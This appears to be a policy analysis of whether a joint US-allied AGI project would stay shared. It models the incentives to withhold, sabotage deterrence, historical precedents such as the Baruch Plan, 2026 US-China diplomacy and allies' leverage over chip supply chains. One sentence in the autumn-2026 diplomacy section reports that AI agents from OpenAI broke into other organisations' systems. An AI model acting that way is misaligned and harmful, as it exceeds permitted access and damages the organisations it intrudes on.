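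A joint project could even increase this danger. Belfield notes that if it absorbed the private developers, it might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. People who fear a seizure of power may feel safer with several competing companies. Others would prefer that nobody built such systems. In November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. ("SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI.)

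### Rival projects and sabotage

Any threat that makes withholding more expensive changes the lead state's calculation. Suppose that, in the illustrative model, other states can impose a cost of *K* = 10 on the lead state if it withholds. It then keeps sharing as long as

18 + 10 ≥ 5 + 200*p*,

where *p* is the chance that withholding brings a decisive advantage. The break-even probability rises from 6.5 to 11.5 percent. If a decisive advantage is worth 2,000 instead of 200, the same threat raises it only from 0.65 to 1.15 percent. Like a partner's contribution, a threat of fixed size matters less as the prize gets larger.

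One such threat is to build a competing AI. Belfield suggests that allies whom the United States excluded could start their own project, using the chips, researchers and electricity they would otherwise have brought to the American one. When he wrote in 2024, the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have been a start toward such a project. But he calls a competing project very much a second-best option. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China, and he doubts they could replace that protection if Washington threatened to withdraw it.

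Rivals could also resort to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate through AI, others sabotage its project before it succeeds. They might start covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. Since each state knows that the others could do this, none should try. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It argues that states would therefore consider sabotage anyway, and that the aim should be to make the resulting standoff more stable.

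Sabotage can also make going alone less likely to work. If rivals could stop half of all attempts, the lead state would need a 13 percent chance of success in the absence of sabotage, rather than 6.5 percent, for withholding to be worthwhile.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how long this would last. Large state-backed projects may become very hard to hack, and better surveillance could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A state might doubt that its rival would risk nuclear war over a data centre, and go ahead with its project.

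Even if deterrence works, it favours a joint project only if rivals treat that project more leniently. China might be just as willing to sabotage an AGI that belonged to the United States and eight allies as one that belonged to the United States alone. Suppose Chinese sabotage would inflict a loss of 10 on a solo project and 8 on a joint one. The lead state would reduce its loss by only 2 if it continued to share, and the break-even probability would rise to only 7.5 percent. If the two losses were equal, the probability would not rise at all. Mutual sabotage would most naturally keep anyone from building the most dangerous systems, which would limit AI without a joint project.

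### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed putting the most dangerous parts of atomic energy under international control. Its scientists expected this monopoly to be temporary. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on atomic policy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its panel of advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the panel's ideas.

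The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, concluded that inspecting national atomic plants would not be enough, because the same plants could make fuel for power stations or for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium mines, enrich uranium and run the reactors that made plutonium. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. If a country was found mining uranium or building an enrichment plant by itself, the others would know at once that it was breaking the agreement.

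The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so if one government seized those on its territory, other countries would still have plants of their own and time to respond. MacAskill's proposal to distribute data centres is based on similar reasoning.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but added penalties for violators, and he insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the remaining secrets only once the control system, including a survey of the world's uranium, was working.

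Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

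The order of steps mattered because either side could stop halfway, and neither government could solve this commitment problem with a promise. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors and put its atomic industry under an authority that it expected America's friends to control. If the plan then collapsed, the United States would still have had its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

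The Soviet government may not have wanted an agreement, whatever the terms. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. The United States also made its offer look less generous by testing two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Historians still disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded.

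The failure to put nuclear technology under joint control is strong evidence against the idea that fear of misuse by one state leads to sharing, because the fear was real and recent. States later settled for international inspections of nuclear plants that countries ran themselves, which was closer to the approach the Acheson-Lilienthal panel had rejected.

If states signed an AGI agreement early enough, it would have an advantage over the Baruch Plan, because no state would yet have AGI and so none would have to give it up first. But states would have to agree to limits before anyone knew how powerful AGI would be or who was closest to it, and a government that thought it was ahead might prefer to wait.

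### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually found a way to check each other's weapons without sharing them. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty. American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough with distant earthquake sensors.

In 1988 the two governments let each other's scientists measure one test at close range. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an American test on 17 August, and American scientists went to the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan for one on 14 September. The Americans placed a cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened showed the size of the explosion. Both sides took precautions to keep the instruments from revealing how the bomb worked. In 1990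 they agreed on detailed rules for checking, and the treaty came into force that December.

This is a better model than the Baruch Plan for what frightened rivals might do about AGI. Belfield describes a comparable method for AI chips. An auditor would send random chips a cryptographic challenge, and a slow answer might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about what the chip was computing. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly wants an American AGI project to develop ways to verify international limits on AI, even if no agreement exists yet.

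The comparison is limited because the treaty restricted the size of explosions directly, while the computing power that goes into a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. An AI developer can also make a model more dangerous by improving its algorithms, which would not show up in a count of chips. By 1988 both countries had thousands of warheads, so an error of 20 kilotons would not have given either a decisive advantage, but a hidden training run might.

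### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Governments had more reason to worry about AI in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems. At talks in Manhattan on 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials. The talks left out controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

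Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the alert channel at their summit later that week. They also set up a dialogue on AI and planned another high-level exchange by November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). But public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

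The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

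The United States was also trying to slow China's AI development. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was in charge of warning China about AI accidents, but his Treasury Department had also helped write the chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

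Countries that might join an American project asked for more international cooperation, but mostly on oversight. On 9 November Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits the signatories to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish the results that aren't sensitive. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers also promised to make sure they could shut down their systems, and governments promised to clarify who would be liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

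Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended the Paris meeting, but their countries were not among the first to sign the declaration, which remained open to others.

Nine days later, in Shenzhen, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the absence of global AI governance "an enormous risk" to the economy and democracy, among other things. NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* reports that he wanted governments, "at a minimum", to develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons on responding to incidents. Belfield and MacAskill both want Canada as a partner in their projects, but Carney's minimum did not include a share in anyone's model.

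These talks are only weak evidence about fear of misuse by a state. Most of the dangers governments discussed, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, threaten both the United States and China, and two governments can cooperate against a common danger even if they barely trust each other. The understanding on military decisions comes closest to addressing fear of an attack, but neither side has published a way to check compliance.

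### Oversight or capability

Fear of misuse is a much stronger reason to share oversight of AGI than to give more states their own. Suppose each of MacAskill's nine founders has an independent 2 percent chance each year of coming under a government that would misuse AGI. If one founder holds the only copy, the yearly risk of misuse is 2 percent. If all nine have working copies, the risk that at least one will misuse it is about 17 percent. If six of the nine must agree before the model can run, the risk is far below one in a million.

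The calculation leaves out how bad the misuse would be. A government that misused AGI while eight others had it would face opponents with the same tools, and might achieve much less than a government with the only copy. This is the best argument for giving partners the weights. It is fairly persuasive if the main danger is domination by one state, but much less so if one bad government could do catastrophic harm, for example with an engineered disease, before the others responded.

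A lock that needs several keys avoids this trade-off, but it is slow in an emergency. The members would also still need inspections to catch secret training elsewhere. Rivals could join those inspections without receiving the model.

Inspection alone would probably not satisfy a partner that feared domination, because an inspector can do little after discovering that an ally has broken its word. The partner would want a veto or its own AGI. But the United States does not share Canada's fear of American domination, and it has little reason to grant Canada a veto unless Canada can offer or withhold something the United States needs.

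## Whether dependence on partners' inputs keeps sharing in place

The third reply to the objection is that a lead state would lose too much by cheating partners it needs to build its next data centre. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. If the United States cheated the Netherlands in a joint AGI project, the Dutch government could stop ASML from supplying the factories that make the project's chips.

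Partners already have leverage through the inputs they supply, while the lead state would first have to grant them a veto or an inspection right. The AI supply chain is also unusually concentrated. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Forethought thinks the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. But this dependence may not last, and partners may not dare to use their leverage.

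### Hold-up

Economists call a similar problem between companies *hold-up*. It can arise when a company invests in specific assets, which *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) defines as those worth much more inside a particular relationship than outside it. In 1919, Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors. Fisher could not have switched to other carmakers quickly or cheaply, so General Motors could have waited until the plant was ready and then demanded a lower price.

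Suppose a partner can spend 7 on a plant whose output is worth 10 to an AGI project but only 2 to anyone else. Once the plant is built, the partner is better off accepting any price above 2 from the project than selling elsewhere. If the two sides split the difference between 2 and 10, the price is 6 and the partner loses 1. A partner that foresees this won't build the plant, even though it would create a net gain of 3. If other customers would pay 6 for the output, the price would be 8 and the partner would build. Partners are therefore safer contributing things that others also want, such as chips, than equipment that fits only one American data centre.

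A long contract helps, but no contract covers everything. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that whoever owns an asset has the "residual" right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher wants an extra print run that its contract doesn't mention, the owner of the printing press can refuse, and so can charge more for agreeing. People who expect to be in the weaker bargaining position have less reason to invest beforehand.

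An AGI treaty would leave many decisions open, because nobody can describe in advance what the models will be able to do. If a partner paid for a data centre in Texas, the United States would in practice make those decisions, whatever share of the building the partner owned. A factory in Taiwan, by contrast, stays under Taiwanese law. Location can matter more than ownership between states, as it did in autumn 2025, when the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen.

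The lead state can also face hold-up if it designs its data centres around one supplier's chips. Williamson (1983) points out in *Credible Commitments* that specialised, irreversible investments, which he compares to hostages, can support an exchange when each side makes some to reassure the other. An American factory full of machines that only ASML can service would be a hostage of this kind, and it should reassure the Netherlands that the United States has reason to keep cooperating.

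### How the three projects depend on their partners

The space station needs constant input from its partners. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere lowers it by roughly two kilometres a month, and Russian engines and cargo ships have provided most of the thrust that pushes it back up. The Russian modules, in turn, get part of their electricity from American solar panels.

From 2011, when NASA retired the space shuttle, until 2020, astronauts could reach the station only on Russian rockets. Russia took advantage of this, and the price of a seat rose from a little over $20 million in 2006 to more than $80 million by 2018. But Russia kept flying Americans after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, and the partnership also survived the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, even as ESA ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover. This is good evidence that mutual dependence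 can keep governments working together on a project after they become hostile, at least when neither gains much military power by leaving.

NASA also spent those years paying American companies to replace the Russian rockets. SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020, and American cargo ships have since raised the station's orbit. The United States still benefits from Russian help but needs it less than it did.

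ITER depends on its members for particular parts until it is complete. Russia made one of the reactor's six large ring-shaped magnets and delivered it in early 2023, about a year into the war in Ukraine. The other members had no spare and would have needed years to make one. After assembly, ITER will still need money and replacement parts, but a member that has delivered its magnet can no longer threaten to withhold it.

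An AI project needs new chips to grow, but it can keep using the ones it has. They break down gradually over several years, and a finished model can run on them without help from abroad. Partners could eventually bring down the space station by cutting off its supplies, but an AI project cut off from new chips would carry on at its existing size.

### Who makes the chips

An American company such as Nvidia usually designs an advanced AI chip, and TSMC in Taiwan makes it. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, provide most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC prints the circuits with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the only tools that can print the smallest patterns, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The Innovator, drawing on a report by the Future Society, lists less famous European suppliers, including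 Carl Zeiss in Germany, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, and EV Group in Austria, which has 56 percent of the market for equipment that bonds silicon wafers.

Taiwan's position is the strongest, because TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips and could stop shipping them immediately. The Netherlands also has a monopoly, but withholding its machines would take longer to have an effect, since TSMC would still have those it had already bought. South Korea's position is weaker because an American company, Micron, makes the same kind of memory in smaller quantities. A Korean cutoff would hurt the project without stopping its growth entirely.

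*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how companies create such positions by accident and governments then use them. Economic networks tend to form hubs because newcomers prefer to join whatever everyone else already uses. If its domestic laws allow, a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Where several states share control of the hubs, they may have to act together to do this.

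One of their two main cases is SWIFT, a network based in Belgium that banks use to send each other payment instructions. They expected the United States and its allies to be able to cut countries off from it as long as those governments agreed. But in November 2018 SWIFT suspended a number of Iranian banks after Washington reimposed sanctions that the European Union opposed. Being based in Europe did not protect SWIFT from American pressure, because banks everywhere need access to dollars. ASML may be similarly exposed to American pressure.

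### What the United States could do in return

American companies design most AI chips and sell most of the software used to design them. Germany's Siemens has about 13 percent of the market for this software, according to The Innovator, but it got that business by buying an American company, Mentor Graphics, in 2017. Part of the light source in an EUV machine comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. If the Netherlands blocked sales of EUV machines to American projects, the United States could block exports of those parts, and ASML might be unable to build the machines for anyone.

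The United States has used this kind of leverage against TSMC. In 2020 it extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories made with American technology for the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, but TSMC took no new orders from it and stopped deliveries that September.

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would let the American government restrict exports from other countries, and is aimed partly at ASML's sales and servicing of older machines in China. According to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), Congress was adding it to the annual defence bill by December 2026, over strong objections from France and the Netherlands. If the Dutch government has trouble protecting ASML's sales to China, it would probably find it even harder to order ASML to stop supplying American customers.

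The companies would also lose their best markets and could not sell the same goods at home instead. ASML earns only 1 percent of its revenue in Europe, as IO+ reports, and TSMC earns more than two-thirds of its revenue from customers in North America.

Security guarantees may be America's strongest counter-leverage, since Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could hardly replace American protection against China. Belfield doubts that Britain or France would extend their nuclear protection to East Asia. He also expects that withholding resources from an American project would slow it relative to China's. Taiwan would accept that only if it were very frightened of Washington. Britain had the same difficulty with its uranium in 1948, because it depended on the bombs that would be made from the ore.

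Suppose that a partner rates the harm of being dominated by the lead state at 100, and that cutting off the inputs it supplies would reduce the chance of domination from 10 to 5 percent. The cutoff is then worth 5 to the partner, which should carry out its threat only if the lost sales and American retaliation would do it less harm than that. If the lead state already looked certain to succeed, a cutoff would only anger a government that would soon be dominant. Partners would therefore have to act early, perhaps before they were sure that the lead state had broken its word.

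### What a cutoff does to the odds

The illustrative model of the lead state's choice already includes the value of its partners' future contributions, since withholding costs it 18 in lost cooperation. But a lead state that loses its supply of chips is also less likely to win a decisive advantage. If the loss halves its chance of success, it keeps sharing as long as

18 ≥ 5 + 200(*p*/2),

where *p* is the chance that withholding would succeed if the inputs kept coming. The break-even probability rises from 6.5 to 13 percent.

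Sabotage that stopped half of all attempts would have the same effect, and both protections double the threshold however much a decisive advantage is worth. If it is worth 2,000 instead of 200, the threshold still doubles, from 0.65 to 1.3 percent. But that is still a very low threshold for a government that believes it is close to a decisive lead.

The threshold falls back to 6.5 percent once stockpiles or domestic plants can replace the partner's inputs. It may fall further, because a partner that is easy to replace contributes less to the yearly value of cooperation. If that value drops from 2 to 1, future cooperation is worth 9 instead of 18, and the lead state stops sharing when *p* exceeds 2 percent. A partner that helps the lead state build its own factories could be less protected than if the lead state had never depended on it.

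The United States is already reducing its dependence on Taiwan's chips to some extent. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, with American subsidies. Belfield was unsure in 2024 how effective these subsidies would be. TSMC planned to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan, Belfield noted, and Taiwan has strong reason to want it there.

### Months to bite and months to win

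Partners can stop a lead state by withholding inputs only if the cutoff takes effect before that state has won. Past cutoffs have taken effect at very different speeds. After the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, China blocked exports of chips from the company's Chinese plant in early October 2025. Carmakers held small stocks of these cheap chips, and Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico by the end of the month.

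Huawei had time to stockpile chips before TSMC's deliveries ended, and it kept selling phones from that stock. The revenue of its consumer business still fell by almost half in 2021, partly because it had sold one of its brands. In August 2023, almost three years after the cutoff, it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

An AGI project would probably be somewhere between the two. Suppose its computing power would normally double every year, and that chips already in factories, warehouses and transit keep it on schedule for six months after the cutoff. From then on it gets no new chips. After *t* months it has

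2^(−(*t* − 6)/12)

of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If it has also stockpiled enough chips for another year of growth, the 6 becomes 18. The table shows how much computing power the project would have left at the moment when, on its original plans, it would have gained a decisive lead.

| Months needed for a decisive lead | Computing power left, no stockpile | Computing power left, one-year stockpile |
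|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 71% | 100% |
| 24 | 35% | 71% |
| 36 | 18% | 35% |

If the lead state needs only six more months to build AGI, cutting off its supply of chips would take effect too late to matter. If it needs two years, it would have about a third of the computing power it had planned on, which could well halve its chance of success. A year's stockpile of chips would make up for at least half of that loss, so partners should worry if the lead state starts buying many more chips than it can use.

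The lead state could also limit the damage from losing its partners' inputs. Better algorithms would let a project with a fixed stock of chips keep making progress, though it would have fewer chips for the experiments that improve those algorithms. The government could take over chips from other users. If the project had been using a fifth of the country's AI chips, seizing the rest would give it five times as many, an increase that would normally take about 28 months. Companies and their customers would be furious, but a government that expected to dominate the world within a year might do it anyway.

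Blocking sales of ASML's machines would work more slowly than blocking sales of chips, because existing factories would stop expanding but keep producing. ASML could speed up the effect by withdrawing its engineers and spare parts, since the machines need regular servicing, but in Taiwan this would also harm TSMC's other customers.

Replacing a foreign factory takes longer than running down a stockpile. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there more than four years later. A cutoff is therefore most useful when the lead state would need between about one and four years to pull ahead of its partners. If it needs less time, the cutoff comes too late, and if it needs more, it may find another supplier first. Faster AI research would let the lead state pull ahead sooner without making a factory any quicker to build, but the state might then no longer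 need the factory.

### Making the dependence last

Partners could try to make chips more like the space station's fuel, so that the project would need their continuing help to use the chips it already had. Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which he compares to giving each a veto. He suggests this as part of an agreement on chip exports, to make smuggled chips useless, but partners in a joint project could also each hold one of the keys needed to approve a run. Belfield warns that the technology will take time to develop.

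The United States would have little reason to agree to the lock unless partners insisted on it before delivering the chips. American companies design most of these chips, so partners would also need to check that nobody had left a way around the lock. The lock would have to cover every large stock of chips in the country, because the United States could otherwise train its next model on chips without it.

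Partners could keep their leverage in simpler ways. They could lease chips instead of selling them, although a lease is hard to enforce once the chips are in the United States. They could host some of the data centres, which their governments could disconnect quickly. They could also keep production of the newest chips at home. If computing power doubles every year, half of the total comes from chips less than a year old, so a partner that supplies only the latest generation still matters considerably.

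A partner can weaken its leverage by advertising it. Farrell and Newman mention that Germany tried to develop wireless before the First World War in response to Britain's dominance of undersea telegraph cables. Similarly, each threat to cut off the United States would strengthen the case in Congress for more American factories. Partners would do better to agree privately on what would trigger a cutoff and say little about it in public.

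### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips. Its founders signed a declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Taiwan, the most important chipmaker, had only guest status.

In June 2026 the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined Pax Silica (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June and said that the initiative would strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models was in force at the time.

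In The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), a State Department representative who was asked about the ban said that "American technology dominance" and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition rested on that understanding. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said that the United States had been careful about releasing its most advanced models so that its friends and partners did not come under attack.

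So Europe's control of important inputs did not get it access to the models, and Washington did not seem to think it should. This is only moderate evidence against the third reply, because European governments don't appear to have threatened to withhold anything. The Netherlands' trade minister used his visit to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act, which directly affects ASML's revenue. The Elcano Royal Institute also argues that Europe bargains badly because it has no common policy on chips.

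Europe also kept its leverage when it joined. The declaration is not legally binding, according to a Euronews report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). It would therefore not oblige the Netherlands to keep supplying the United States if the United States later cheated its partners in an AGI project.

### A project without the United States

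Partners would be more willing to cut off the United States if they had another project to contribute their chips and researchers to. As a second-best option, Belfield suggests an allied project without the United States. He thinks it could compete with a project the United States ran alone, partly because it would deprive the American project of those chips and researchers. But he questions whether the allied project is credible, because the East Asian countries would risk losing American protection by joining, and the project would have few advanced chips without their factories.

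The June export ban made Europeans more interested in an alternative. Davies reported that the ban reminded Europe how quickly the rules could change (*France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026). By September, the French and Dutch governments wanted to "double down" on European action on developing and accessing frontier models (Government of the Netherlands, *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue*, 2026). The EU also plans up to seven very large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", and expects to choose their builders in early 2027 (EconoTimes, *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica*, 2026).

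In October Canada joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a network with 14 supercomputers. BetaKit reported that Canadian researchers and businesses would be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful supercomputer in Germany, and that Canada might later add a public supercomputer it is building for 890 million Canadian dollars. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called the benefit "compute power no one can build alone". This arrangement bases sharing on contributions and doesn't include the United States, and it took much less negotiation than a joint AGI project would.

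JUPITER, with about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips, is also far too small to train a rival to the best American models. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of similar chips, at least 400 times as many. And because Nvidia is American, the United States could restrict the supply of chips for JUPITER's successor.

At a summit in Paris on 2 December, President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought together eight European companies that promised to cooperate on AI: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said there that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year (Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026)).

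The most relevant plan is for ASML, the Netherlands' most important company, and the French AI model developer Mistral to build computing capacity in Europe for training and running advanced models. ASML became a major shareholder in Mistral, an alternative to American AI developers, when it invested €1.3 billion in 2025 (AP's *ASML invests $1.5B in French AI startup Mistral, forming European tech alliance* (2025)), and IO+ reports that ASML added €400 million in September 2026.

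Macron said the day before the summit that Europe had the researchers, companies, clean energy and savings it needed (Enikos (2026)). But none of the eight companies makes leading-edge AI chips, though they plan a centre to design chips, mainly for robots, vehicles and factories. Libnanews' *IA industrielle* points out that the companies named no site for a new chip factory, gave no production capacity and did not break down the investment. Another 80 companies presented projects worth just over €3 billion in total, about a hundredth of the hundreds of billions that Belfield expects a frontier computing cluster to require.

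European governments can't yet credibly threaten to build their own AGI, but even a model weaker than the best American ones may be useful to them. A model a year or two behind the best could find many of the same software flaws and keep hospitals and ministries running if the United States cut off access. Having such a model would make exclusion less harmful to Europe and a threat to withhold ASML's machines more credible. It would not protect Europe from a decisive American lead, and while it ran on Nvidia's chips, the United States would have some control over how far behind it stayed.
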